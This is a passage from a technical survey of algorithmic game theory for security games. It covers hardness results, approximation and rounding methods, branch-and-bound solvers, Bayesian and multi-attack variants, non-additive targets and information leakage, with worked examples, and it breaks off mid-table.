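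A shorter way to solve the DBR is to have the linear program minimise the total expected loss for the given weights instead of the largest loss. Its solution is then a mixture of best responses, so any set of routes in the mixture solves the DBR. The conversion into routes still works because removing crossings never lowers any ship's chance of protection.

### Why limited acceleration makes the problem hard

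The 2014 hardness result and the 2017 algorithm concern different patrols. A speed limit of δ places per time step restricts only how far a patrol can move from its current place, while an acceleration limit makes its next move also depend on its previous one. Xu and colleagues proved the DBR NP-hard, by a reduction from vertex cover, when a patrol's speed can change by at most 2(δ − 1) from one step to the next. The speed limit alone allows changes of up to 2δ, so the acceleration limit forbids only the sharpest reversals. If δ = 2, for example, a boat moving up at full speed can stop in the next step but cannot turn back.

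With a limit on changes of speed, crossing patrols can no longer exchange destinations. If δ = 1, for example, a patrol cannot change speed. Suppose one patrol travels from place 0 through 1 to 2, and another from 2 through 1 to 0. Without the limit, both could turn back at place 1 and cover the same places without crossing, but with it they have to cross, which breaks the ordering that the 2017 algorithm relies on. A layered graph can record each patrol's speed as well as its place, but then several nodes represent the same place at the same time. Two patrols that pass through this place at different speeds occupy different nodes, and the flow counts the ship there twice.

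If the rules allow an arbitrary list of moves instead of a speed limit, the flow method still works when each patrol protects only its own node, but the DBR is NP-hard even on a line when ranges overlap. The proof is a direct reduction from vertex cover. Given a graph G, each vertex gets a fixed route, which a patrol has to follow from beginning to end. Each time point corresponds to an edge of G. At that time, the routes of the edge's two endpoints are at neighbouring places, and a patrol at either place protects a ship halfway between them. Then k patrols can protect every ship exactly when k vertices touch every edge of G. These routes have to jump past one another, which a speed limit would prevent.

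Behnezhad and colleagues expect their method to extend to obstacles and to speed limits that vary from place to place, as long as identical patrols never need to cross. But if the input has to list the permitted moves from every place, the running time is no longer polynomial in the number of digits in M.

### Two dimensions and travelling attackers

Patrols on a plane cannot be ordered from lowest to highest. Behnezhad and colleagues name the day graph as the main part of their method that would need a new idea to work on a plane, because it depends on the gaps between neighbouring patrols. The same group took up the problem in *Spatio-Temporal Games Beyond One Dimension* (Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2018).

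With overlapping ranges, the problem on a plane is hard even at a single moment. The DBR then places k discs of a fixed size to cover the most weight, and deciding whether k such discs can cover all of a given set of points is NP-hard. The defender can reduce the expected loss to zero only if some placement protects every ship, so finding the equilibrium is also NP-hard. On a line, the discs become intervals, and placing them from left to right solves the problem. If each patrol protects only its own node, the flow method works on any graph, so the number of dimensions doesn't matter.

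In the games above, only the defender travels, and the attacker appears at a ship. Černý, Ling and colleagues, in *Layered Graph Security Games*, let both sides choose routes through a layered graph. If the attacker incurs a penalty for every meeting with a patrol, the expected payoff depends only on how likely each side is to use each arc. Both sides' strategies are then flows, and one linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If a single meeting ends the attack, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard, and even computing a best response can be intractable.

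In one of their examples, an attacker passes through two stages and takes the upper or lower road at each, while a patrol tosses a coin to choose one road for both stages. Under the first rule, all the attacker's routes have the same expected loss, because staying on one road leads to two meetings half the time and switching roads always leads to exactly one. Under the second rule, staying on one road succeeds half the time and switching always fails. An attacker who uses each road half the time at each stage may always stay on one road or always switch. Both strategies have the same flow, because a flow does not record which first move goes with which second move.

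A patrol that responds to alarms faces another kind of routing problem. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2017) proves that finding the patrol's optimal strategy is FNP-hard even on trees. FNP is the counterpart of NP for problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. If the alarm system gives no false alarms and misses no attacks, the patrol should wait at one place until a signal comes, so the hard part is choosing where to wait and how to respond.

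## NP-hard best responses: approximation and exact search

If the DBR is NP-hard, the defender can settle for an approximate solution or run an exact search that may take exponential time. The quality of the approximation depends on the set system. With identical guards on overlapping schedules, a simple algorithm always secures at least 63 per cent of the best possible weight. For airport screening, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful share of that weight unless P = NP.

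### Airport screening

The US Transportation Security Administration screens about 800 million passengers a year. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016), joint work with the agency, sorts passengers into categories by flight and risk level. The agency assigns risk levels from information such as flight history. Each passenger goes through one of several teams of screening tools, each with a known chance of detecting each kind of weapon. The attacker chooses a flight and a weapon but cannot choose a risk level. *Scaling-up Stackelberg Security Games Applications using Approximations* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agency was still testing the approach in 2018.

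The best response is a packing problem, in which the defender fits the most valuable checks into the tools' limited capacities. The proof that it includes the independent set problem, which Xu leaves to the reader, starts from a graph and builds an airport with

- one tool for each edge, which can check a single passenger,
- one team for each vertex, which needs the tools of all the edges at that vertex and a further single-use tool of its own,
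- one flight for each vertex, with a single passenger of weight 1.

Teams at neighbouring vertices need the same tool, so they cannot both work. The groups of teams that can work together are exactly the independent sets, so the number of passengers checked in a best response equals the size of the largest independent set. If the graph is a ring of five vertices, the teams can check at most two of the five passengers.

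Brown and colleagues proved that solving the screening game is NP-hard, and Xu derived the same result from the equivalence theorem. Sinha and colleagues use a version with only one category of passengers, so the attacker has no choice to make, the defender has no reason to randomise, and solving the game is the same as solving the DBR. Because their rules require every passenger to be checked, they add a team that has ample capacity but never detects anything. With the ring of five and five passengers, the best chance of catching the attacker is 2/5.

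Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the largest independent set in an n-vertex graph within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε above 0. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to screening games. An earlier version of the paper, *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2017), ruled out only logarithmic factors. Using a single team is already within a factor of n of the best, so in the worst case a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee hardly anything more.

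### Splitting a tool's capacity

These limits concern the worst case, and Brown and colleagues found a method that did well on random games. It starts from a compact linear program whose variables are the average numbers of passengers each team checks in each category. The solution respects every tool's capacity, but it may not be a mixture of real plans. On the ring of five, the program assigns half a passenger to each team, for a total of 2.5 effective checks, while the true maximum is 2. On a complete graph with ten vertices, the program's total is 5 and the true maximum is 1.

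Budish and colleagues' theorem, which works for patrols on trees, would make every solution implementable if the limits split into two families, each made up of nested or disjoint groups. The passenger counts form one such family, but the tools' limits usually overlap. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, two tools can check six passengers each, and each of the nine passengers goes through tool 1, tool 2 or both. Passengers who go through both count toward each tool's limit, and neither tool's group contains the other's.

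The Marginal Guided Algorithm (MGA) removes the overlap by reserving part of one tool's capacity for the passengers who go through both. In the example, the compact program sends 3 passengers through tool 1 alone, 2.8 through both tools and 3.2 through tool 2 alone. Splitting the six places at tool 2 would rule out this solution, because a split of three and three leaves too few places for the 3.2, and reserving only two for passengers who use both tools leaves too few for the 2.8. Splitting tool 1's six places into three and three allows the solution, so by the theorem real plans can produce it.

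If no split keeps the solution, the algorithm may have to take the two nearest splits and mix plans from both. The result is always implementable, and it is optimal if the algorithm never has to do this. Trying every split would always find the optimum but takes far too long.

Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with five risk levels, five tools and ten teams. Its payoff matched the compact program's upper bound even when it had to compromise. Column generation, which they stopped after 1,000 rounds, took orders of magnitude longer and gave lower payoffs. Sinha and colleagues later ran MGA with eight tools and 20 teams, and it could not handle more than 110 flights within an hour, whereas up to 220 flights an hour can leave Atlanta airport.

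### How good a greedy best response is

Coverage problems are easier to approximate. Suppose k identical guards each take one schedule, and schedules may overlap. The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the schedule that covers the most new weight. Adding all k schedules of the best response would close the gap between the weight covered so far and the weight the best response covers, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice adds at least as much weight, so each step shrinks the gap to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous size.

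After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best weight, which is 1/4 for two guards and less than 1/e, or about 0.368, for every k. The greedy algorithm therefore covers at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent, of the best weight. For the earlier row of four targets with weights 3, 4, 4 and 3, it covered 11 out of 14, or 79 per cent, and the guarantee for two guards is 75 per cent. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e for every k, unless P = NP.

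### From approximate best responses to approximate equilibria

An approximate oracle can still solve a game approximately, for example with Freund and Schapire's method, which shifts attack probabilities towards poorly covered targets in each round. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the value of the game is v, and the oracle always returns an allocation within ε of the best. The best allocation earns at least v against any attack probabilities, so the oracle's allocations earn at least v − ε on average. Over many rounds, the shifting rule ensures that the attacker does almost as well as if they had always struck the best single target. The defender can therefore choose at random among the oracle's allocations and earn at least v − ε minus a small error, whichever target the attacker strikes. With 100 targets, this error falls to 0.01 after about 23,000 rounds.

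*Dueling Algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves a more general result for games in which both sides may have huge strategy sets. Its bound on the error in the game is proportional to the cube root of the oracle's error, so making the bound ten times smaller requires an oracle a thousand times as accurate. Xu notes that this still gives a polynomial-time method if the oracle's running time grows only polynomially with its accuracy.

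The greedy algorithm guarantees a fraction α of the largest weight instead of an absolute error. The defender's payoff is Σ_i c_i y_i + w·e, so if no c_i is negative, an allocation with at least α times the largest weight earns at least α times the best payoff. By the same averaging argument, the defender can guarantee almost αv in the game.

The argument fails if the payoffs are losses. Suppose an attack strategy puts 100 at stake and the best allocation saves 99, so the defender loses 1. An algorithm that guarantees 63.2 per cent of the maximum weight may save only 62.6, and the defender then loses 37.4.

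Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for coverage games can guarantee a loss within a fixed multiple of the minimum. In the games built from exact cover by 3-sets, the defender can avoid all loss exactly when a cover exists. Since any multiple of zero is zero, an algorithm with this guarantee would have to find a strategy with no loss whenever a cover exists.

Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the optimal strategies, but it changes how far a strategy's payoff can be from the optimum and still be within 5 per cent of it. A percentage guarantee is therefore informative only if the payoffs have a meaningful zero point.

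### When marshals may not share a flight

The greedy guarantee assumes that two guards may cover the same target. Sinha and colleagues model air marshals who must fly their whole tour and may not share a flight, so the defender faces a packing problem instead of a coverage problem. Any graph can be encoded in this model. Each vertex gets a tour with one valuable flight of its own, and each edge becomes a worthless flight shared by the tours of its two endpoints. Two marshals cannot take the tours of neighbouring vertices, so with enough marshals the best response corresponds to a largest independent set.

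Sinha and colleagues prove that the game is as hard to approximate as a screening game, but their proof relies on an extreme choice of payoffs. For a graph with n vertices, the defender gets k if a marshal is on the attacked flight and k − 2n otherwise, where k is at most n. A simple strategy that protects every valuable flight at least half the time stops at least half as many attacks as the best strategy, yet it earns 0 while the best strategy can earn k.

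The game is still hard to approximate if the payoffs are 1 for stopping an attack on a valuable flight and 0 for failing to. Suppose the graph can be coloured with q colours so that neighbours always differ. The defender can choose a colour at random and send marshals on all the tours of that colour, which protects each valuable flight with probability 1/q. If q is the smallest number of colours that works, the best strategy can improve on 1/q by at most a logarithmic factor. An algorithm that approximates the value of the game would therefore approximate the smallest number of colours almost as well, and David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating that number within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard.

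If marshals may share flights, the greedy algorithm again guarantees 63.2 per cent of the weight when they are identical.

### From approximate equilibria back to best responses

Xu (2016) left open whether an algorithm that approximately solves the games over E also yields approximate best responses. Sinha and colleagues give a partial answer in a broader model, where coverage of a target can be any weighted sum of the defender's assignments. They combine everything the defender can protect into a single target, so the payoff is proportional to the weight w·x. If a mixed strategy is within a factor r of the best, so is at least one allocation in the mixture. Their theorem is stated in the opposite direction, from best responses to games, but the proof shows the direction from games to best responses. The combined game is not a security game over E in Xu's sense, because there the attacker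 must choose one of the original targets.

The ellipsoid argument from the exact case can be adapted to Xu's games if the algorithm returns strategies for both players. Suppose its defender strategy z guarantees at least α times the most that any allocation earns against its attacker strategy y. To search for an allocation of weight W, the ellipsoid method proposes vectors x with w·x ≥ W. For each x, the algorithm solves Xu's test game, in which coverage x would earn 1 at every target.

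- If z guarantees at least α, it covers every target i with probability at least αx_i. Its average weight is then at least αW, so one of its allocations weighs at least that much.
- If z guarantees less than α, every allocation earns less than 1 against y. Since x would earn exactly 1, this gives a cut that excludes x.

Repeating the search for different values of W gives an allocation within a factor of about α of the best. The argument does not cover algorithms that return only the defender's strategy, because they provide no cut.

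### Guards on a plane

Some coverage problems have much better approximations than 63 per cent. *Security Games on a Plane* (Gan, An and colleagues, 2017) studies guards that can be placed anywhere on a plane and protect all targets within a fixed distance, such as drones watching ships. Circles drawn around each target, with the guard's range as their radius, divide the plane into regions. A guard protects the same targets from anywhere in a region, so only about n² positions need to be considered for n targets.

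The game is NP-hard, but its zero-sum version has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which can guarantee any chosen share of the optimum below 100 per cent. Suppose each guard's range is one unit across. The algorithm lays a square grid over the plane with lines l units apart and removes every guard whose range crosses a line. Shifting the grid diagonally by one unit at a time gives l different grids, and a guard's range can cross the lines of at most two of them. Choosing a grid at random therefore reduces each target's coverage by at most a fraction 2/l, or 20 per cent for l = 10.

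Each remaining guard protects targets in only one cell, so the algorithm solves each cell separately. Covering a whole cell takes at most 2l² guards, so the algorithm tries every placement of up to that many guards and then uses a recursion to divide the guards among the cells. This solves the DBR for the restricted allocations, which lets the ellipsoid method compute the defender's mixed strategy. For l = 10, trying every placement can take on the order of n^400 steps, which is polynomial but impractical.

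For their experiments, Gan and colleagues therefore replaced the ellipsoid method with column generation and the list of placements with faster searches. On random zero-sum games with up to 1,000 targets, the approximation was much faster than the exact method on the larger games. Its solutions were nearly optimal in most runs, although the guarantee was only 80 per cent.

When the two sides value targets differently, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the defender's best payoff, unless P = NP. The proof adds a remote decoy target. The attacker gets 1 from an unguarded ordinary target, 1/2 from a guarded one, and 1/2 from the decoy if it is unguarded. An ordinary target that is unguarded even occasionally gives the attacker more than 1/2 on average, so the attacker strikes the decoy only if the defender always protects every ordinary target and never protects the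 decoy. The defender gets 1/2 from an attack on the decoy and almost nothing from any other attack. An algorithm that guarantees a fixed share must therefore determine whether the guards can cover all the ordinary targets at once.

Approximation is possible again if the defender requires a safety margin, meaning that the attacker must prefer the chosen target by at least ε, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The same method then achieves at least 1 − 2/l of the best payoff possible with margin ε, although its solution may have a margin as small as ε − 2/l. A margin is useful anyway because patrols don't follow plans exactly.

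### Rounding and repairing a compact solution

Sinha and colleagues avoid computing best responses by solving the compact program, rounding its solution at random to whole numbers, and repairing any plan that violates the constraints. Their example has three categories, with 2, 5 and 10 passengers. The X-ray machine can check 7 passengers and the metal detector 15. The table lists how many passengers from each category go to each team.

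| Team | Compact program | After rounding | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| X-ray and metal detector | 1.5, 3, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 3, 0 |
| Metal detector only | 0, 0.5, 9.5 | 0, 0, 9 | 0, 0, 10 |

The rounding uses a single random number per category, like the method for railway inspectors, and preserves each entry's average. In this draw, 8 passengers need the X-ray machine, which is one too many. The repair moves one passenger from the largest category, where one person affects the chance of detection least, to the metal detector.

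Scheduling air marshals requires only the step that removes assignments, since a marshal can stay idle. Sinha and colleagues prove that the payoff for k marshals is within a factor of 2^C × k of the best, where C is the largest number of other flights that share a tour with any one flight. In their experiments, ten marshals choose from 1,000 tours of five flights each. With 900 flights, a typical flight shares tours with about 22 others, so the factor is over 40 million. The proof also requires nonnegative payoffs, but the experiments use losses of 1 for an attack on a protected flight and 2 to 10 for an unprotected one. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured performance.

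Rounding took a few seconds, while column generation reached the one-hour limit at 700 flights. With 300 flights, the rounded strategies' payoffs were 19 per cent worse than those of column generation, and with 900 they were 5 per cent worse. With 3,500 flights, roughly the daily number of international departures from the United States, rounding took less than 5 seconds, but there was no exact solution to compare it with.

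The 5 per cent figure makes the method look better than it is. Ten marshals can protect at most 50 of the 900 flights, which would reduce the expected loss only from 10 to about 7.6 even without restrictions on tours. Five per cent of 7.6 is about a sixth of that reduction. The column generation runs used for comparison at 900 flights may also not have finished, in which case the true optimum could be better than their result.

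For airport screening, rounding took 10 seconds with 110 flights and lost at most 1.5 per cent compared with MGA. With 280 flights, more than Atlanta's hourly maximum, it took less than 25 seconds.

### Integer programs and branch-and-bound

An exact oracle for an NP-hard DBR usually relies on integer programming. For k identical guards on schedules, let s_j be 1 if a guard takes schedule j, and let z_i be 1 if target i is covered. The DBR is then:

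maximise Σ_i w_i z_i

subject to

- Σ_j s_j ≤ k,
- z_i is at most the sum of s_j over the schedules j that contain target i,
- every s_j and z_i is 0 or 1.

A branch-and-bound solver first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the weight. If the solution contains fractions, the solver picks a variable, creates one problem in which it is 0 and another in which it is 1, and computes a new bound for each. It discards a problem when its bound is no higher than the weight of the best allocation found so far.

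In the earlier example with two triangles and three guards, where every target has weight 1, the linear program puts 1/2 on each of the six pairs, for a bound of 6. If the solver branches on one of the pairs, the bound falls to 5.5 whether or not a guard takes that pair. Since the covered weight is a whole number, no allocation can cover more than five targets. Allocations that cover five are easy to find, so one split is enough to prove them optimal. But in the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

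Column generation does not need an exact best response in every round, because any allocation that improves the current solution is enough. Gan and colleagues therefore run a greedy algorithm first and call the exact one only when the greedy algorithm finds no improvement. Without the exact check, column generation could stop before reaching an optimal solution. For identical guards on schedules, dividing the weight of the greedy algorithm's allocation by 0.632 gives an upper bound on the weight of any allocation.

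### Branch-and-price for air marshals

Computing a Stackelberg equilibrium requires solving a linear program for each target, and when there are many schedules, each program needs column generation. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardes and colleagues, 2010) presents ASPEN, a solver that combines column generation with branch-and-bound (branch-and-price). ASPEN first runs a fast algorithm that relaxes the scheduling rules to get upper bounds on the defender's payoff. It uses these bounds to start with the most promising targets and skip those that cannot improve on the best payoff found. To find new allocations, it represents the assignment of marshals to schedules as a network flow, which avoids listing all the combinations.

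Bounds can save work, as in the earlier game where a guard tours either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. If the guard could skip stops, the defender could get 9⅔ from an attack on target 1. An attack on any other target can give the defender at most 1. The exact program for target 1 gives 9.5, so the defender doesn't need to solve the programs for the other three targets.

Sinha and colleagues report that ASPEN can handle at most about 200 flights. They also learned from the company that manages the air marshals' software that the software solves a zero-sum version of the game by column generation. Even this takes hours, and the run stops before it is complete.

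Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016) prove in *Get Me to My GATE On Time* that screening games in which the two sides value flights differently are also NP-hard. Their solver uses MGA inside a branch-and-bound search. According to Sinha and colleagues, it takes thousands of seconds and loses more than 11 per cent on zero-sum games.

### Random games as tests

Researchers usually test these solvers on random games, because the values that agencies assign to real targets are secret. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) proves that random games can be unrealistically easy for the defender. In its model, the defender's loss and the attacker's gain from each unguarded target are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and both are 0 if the target is guarded.

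Suppose there are 10,000 targets and one guard, who can protect any one of them. About 100 targets give the attacker a reward above 0.99, and the defender loses only about 0.01 if the least harmful of these is attacked. To make the attacker choose that target, the defender needs to cover each of the other 99 with a probability of at most about 0.01, which one guard can do. The guard thus reduces the expected loss to about 0.01, from an average of 0.5 when there is no guard and the attacker strikes the most rewarding target.

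The proof requires the two sides' payoffs to be independent, but Krever and colleagues observed similar effects in experiments with random zero-sum games and with random target values on realistic maps. GUARD therefore builds games from public data. Its anti-poaching games use 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Its infrastructure protection games use 23,607 features in and around New York City, such as power lines, clinics and schools, along with census counts of nearby residents. GUARD also includes solvers based on linear programming, adding strategies one at a time, and learning from repeated play.

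The experiments on screening, guards in the plane and rounding all used random payoffs, so the solvers may be slower or less accurate on real airports and coastlines.

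## Games where an easy best response does not make the equilibrium easy

The equivalence between solving games and finding best responses assumes a single attacker who strikes one target and whose payoffs the defender knows. It also assumes that the attacker does not have to travel to the target and never sees where the guards are on the day, though the attacker may know the coverage probabilities. Without these assumptions, an equilibrium can be hard to compute even when the guards are interchangeable and the ordinary DBR only requires picking the k heaviest targets.

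### Several types of attacker

An airport may face thieves, smugglers and terrorists, who value its terminals differently. In a Bayesian security game, the defender knows how likely each type of attacker is and what each type gains from each target, but not which type will come.

When there are several types of attacker, a Stackelberg commitment has to account for each type's reply. With one type, the defender can solve a linear program for each target and keep the best result. With several, the same method needs a linear program for each combination of replies, which means 100^6, or 10^12, linear programs for 100 targets and six types. The method takes polynomial time if the number of types is fixed, but not if it can grow.

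No other method avoids this growth in general, unless P = NP. Conitzer reports a proof, joint with Yuqian Li, Dmytro Korzhyk and Ronald Parr, that the best commitment is NP-hard to compute even when every guard can protect any target. The reduction below, from the independent set problem, follows from the definitions and shows what makes the problem hard, though it is not their proof.

Take a graph with n vertices and m edges. The game has one target for each vertex and two more targets, a vault and a trap. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes a vertex target, 0 for the vault and 2 for the trap, and guards make almost no difference to these payoffs. There are n guards, who may stay idle. The types of attacker are all equally likely, and each is interested in only two or three targets:

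- The type for vertex v gets 1 from target v if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, and always gets 1/3 from the trap. This type goes to the trap if the coverage of v is at least 2/3.
- The type for edge uv gets 1 from target u or target v if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, and always gets 2/3 from the vault. This type goes to the vault unless the coverage of u or v is at most 1/3.

The defender wants high coverage at each vertex, to send its type to the trap, but low coverage on at least one end of each edge, to keep the edge's type away from the vault. Let S be the set of vertices with coverage of at least 2/3. The defender does best to leave all other vertices unguarded. Summed over all types, its payoff is then n + m, plus 1 for each vertex in S, minus 1 for each edge with both ends in S. If S contains two neighbours, removing one of them loses 1 for the vertex and gains at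 least 1 from the edges. Some best S is therefore an independent set, and the best total is n + m plus the size of the largest independent set.

On a ring of five vertices, the best total is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, an average of 1.2 over the ten types. Guarding every vertex or none gives an average of only 1. The defender's best response is trivial in this game because there is a guard for every vertex. Choosing which types to lure where is hard, since the types' replies can conflict in as many ways as the edges of a graph.

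### Why the zero-sum version stays easy

The conflict disappears if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, whichever type comes. Let π_θ be the probability of type θ, and let ζ_θi and ρ_θi be its payoffs from target i when a guard is there and when none is. The defender solves a single linear program:

minimise Σ_θ π_θ v_θ

subject to

- v_θ ≥ ζ_θi x_i + ρ_θi (1 − x_i) for every type θ and target i,
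- x is implementable.

Here v_θ is the most that type θ can gain. The defender's only aim is to lower the type's best payoff, so the defender does not need to predict which target a type will choose.

The dual has a variable y_θi for each type and target, which is the probability that type θ comes and strikes target i. The number of variables grows with the number of types times n, so five types and 100 targets give 500 of them, plus the limit t on the weight that any allocation can save. The constraints are again w·e ≤ t for every allocation e, with

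w_i = Σ_θ y_θi (ρ_θi − ζ_θi).

These weights are never negative, so one ordinary DBR call checks all the constraints. A fast DBR algorithm therefore lets us solve the zero-sum game in polynomial time for any set system E and any number of types listed in the input.

### The open problem about Nash equilibrium

If the attacker cannot observe the coverage probabilities, the natural solution is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which the defender best-responds to the mixture of attacks by all the attacker types and each type best-responds to the defender. In October 2026, Conitzer posed the open problem of whether such an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time when the guards are interchangeable and the input lists all the types, targets and payoffs. Conitzer's group has an algorithm that seems fast, but they can't prove that it always takes polynomial time.

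With a single type, a Nash equilibrium comes from a zero-sum partner game whose attack probabilities are the original y_i multiplied by (r_i − c_i)/(ρ_i − ζ_i) and divided by a common number λ. With several types, each type θ needs its own divisor λ_θ, because its attack probabilities must add up to 1. The defender's weights then keep their proportions only if type θ has probability proportional to π_θ λ_θ in the partner game. But λ_θ depends on the equilibrium attacks, so the partner game is not known until the original one is solved. This difficulty disappears if, for each type, (r_i − c_i)/(ρ_θi − ζ_θi) is the same at every target, because λ_θ is then known in advance.

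Conitzer has publicised the problem since 2015. In the 2026 blog post *More on AI and math*, Conitzer describes giving it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found some approaches and solvable special cases but no general answer. The October statement also cites a 2026 manuscript by a newer model, ChatGPT-6 Astra, for evidence that the equilibria are interchangeable in generic games (those without coincidences among the payoffs), as they are with a single type. No solution to the main problem seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

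### Several attacks at once

An attacker who can strike several targets at once also has many possible replies. With 100 targets and 10 simultaneous attacks there are 1.7 × 10^13, as many as there are ways to place 10 guards. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) studies such games with additive payoffs, where each side's total is the sum of what it gets at the attacked targets. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibrium and proves that the best Stackelberg commitment is NP-hard to compute.

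When the attacker strikes only one target and the allocations are subset-closed, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. With two attacks this can fail even for a single unrestricted guard, as in the following game.

| Target | Defender's payoff (covered, uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered, uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −2 | 9, 10 |
| 2 | −9, −10 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 0, −1 | 1, 2 |

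The attacker always strikes target 1, where a guard saves the defender 2. Guarding either of the other targets saves at most 1, so in the only Nash equilibrium the guard always stands at target 1. The attacker then also strikes target 2, and the defender's total payoff is −10. A defender who can commit does much better by guarding target 2 half the time. Targets 2 and 3 then both give the attacker 2, so under the tie-breaking rule the attacker's other strike is at target 3, and the defender's total payoff is −1 − 1 = −2.

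The Nash algorithm starts with no guards and gradually adds protection, keeping the two sides in equilibrium throughout. In this game, it protects target 1 until a guard is always there, and then target 2. When the coverage of target 2 reaches 1/2, the attacker becomes indifferent between targets 2 and 3 and strikes each half the time. To keep them equally attractive, the algorithm then raises the coverage of target 3 twice as fast as that of target 2. With two guards, it ends at coverage (1, 2/3, 1/3).

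In *Additive Security Games* (2022), Clanin and Bhattacharya classify the possible equilibria of these games into seven types. Their algorithm tests each type with explicit formulas and takes time proportional to the cube of the number of targets. When the guards have restrictions, Wang and Shroff prove that finding a Nash equilibrium with additive payoffs still reduces to the ordinary DBR over E.

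### Why commitment against several attacks is hard

Suppose an attacker with three attacks faces three valuable targets and three decoys. Attacking a decoy always gives the attacker 1 and does the defender no harm. Attacking the valuable targets gives the attacker 2.5, 2 and 2 if they are unguarded and nothing if they are guarded. The defender loses 7, 5 and 5 if these targets are attacked while unguarded, and only slightly less if they are guarded.

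The attacker prefers a decoy to the first valuable target if that target is guarded at least 60 per cent of the time, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. For the other two valuable targets, 50 per cent is enough. Coverage below these levels is almost worthless. A single guard can either deter attacks on the second and third targets, for a loss of 7, or deter attacks on the first target alone, for a loss of 10.

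This is the knapsack problem from the section on budgets, with costs of 6, 5 and 5, a budget of 10 and values of 7, 5 and 5. Any knapsack problem in which each item costs less than the budget can be written in this way, so computing the best commitment is NP-hard even with one guard. The reduction requires coverage thresholds with many digits, because the knapsack problem is easy when the costs are small whole numbers.

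In this example, as in games with several attacker types, the defender's payoff jumps when an attacker switches targets, and there are exponentially many combinations of jumps. If the number of attacks is fixed, the attacker has only polynomially many sets of targets to choose from, and the defender can solve a linear program for each set.

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) studies attacking drones that can strike several times while defending drones chase them. The algorithm divides the city into neighbourhoods, solves a game between one attacker and one defender in each, and then treats the neighbourhoods as targets in a game with several attacks. It is guaranteed to find an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium only if the city's map meets certain conditions, but it outperformed simpler heuristics in tests on 80 real cities.

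### Targets that are worth more together

In some attacks, the total damage differs from the sum of the damage at each target. Destroying one of two parallel bridges may do little harm, while destroying both cuts a city in half. Wang and Shroff illustrate this with a network of 20 computers. They define a network's value as the sum of the squares of the sizes of its connected parts, so the intact network has a value of 20² = 400. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone leaves 19 connected nodes and lowers the value by 400 − 361 = 39. Removing both splits the network into two parts of nine nodes, worth 81 each, and lowers the value by 400 − 162 = 238. Removing node 3 or node 4 alone lowers the value by 75, but removing both lowers it by only 142.

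If the defender can protect one pair and the attacker can strike one pair, a defender who adds up the individual costs expects to lose 78 if nodes 1 and 2 are struck while unprotected, and 150 if the other pair is. The best plan for those losses protects nodes 1 and 2 only 34 per cent of the time, but the best plan for the true costs protects them 63 per cent of the time. If the attacker strikes nodes 1 and 2, the expected loss is about 157 under the first plan and 89 under the second.

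*Non-additive Security Games* (Wang, Liu and Shroff, 2017) restores an additive form by adding "virtual targets". The pair {1, 2} becomes a virtual target worth 238 − 39 − 39 = 160, which the attacker gains only if both nodes are unguarded. The pair {3, 4} is worth 142 − 75 − 75 = −8. In general, the virtual value of a set of targets is its total value minus the virtual values of all its smaller subsets. If only polynomially many sets have a nonzero virtual value, polynomially many variables are enough to describe the game. The defender then needs the probability that each of these sets is entirely unguarded, not only the probability that each target is guarded.

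Solving the game is again connected to finding a best response, but the best-response problem is larger: the defender must find the allocation with the highest total weight over all the virtual targets, where weights can be positive or negative. Wang and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem gives one for the game, and that the converse holds under a further restriction. Wang and Shroff extend the equivalence to restricted guards and to Stackelberg equilibria, in a model with at most a constant number of attacks.

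The larger problem can be hard even if the guards are interchangeable. Suppose an attacker strikes two vertices of a graph G and gains 1 if an edge joins them and both are unguarded, and 0 otherwise. If the attacker picks an edge at random, the defender's best response is to guard k vertices that together touch as many edges as possible. This is the same NP-hard problem as in the earlier game with guards on vertices. Solving the game is also NP-hard, because the defender can reduce the loss to zero only if some k vertices touch every edge.

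Wang and Shroff show that known polynomial-time algorithms can compute the best response for some tree-shaped and sparse networks, for example by minimising a submodular function (one with diminishing returns).

### Attackers who see part of the roster

Pairs of targets also matter if the attacker can learn something about where the guards are on the day, for example from an accomplice who reports whether one terminal is guarded. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies this in the simplest zero-sum game, with k interchangeable guards and no restrictions.

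Their example has four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it is not. An attack on target 3 or 4 gives the defender 2 if the target is guarded and −1 if it is not. If no information leaks to the attacker, the defender does best to guard the four targets with probabilities 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and gets 0 wherever the attack comes. If the attacker learns whether target 1 is guarded before choosing where to strike, the defender's payoff also depends on which mix of rosters produces those probabilities.

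| Defender's mixed strategy | Coverage | Payoff with the leak |
|---|---|---|
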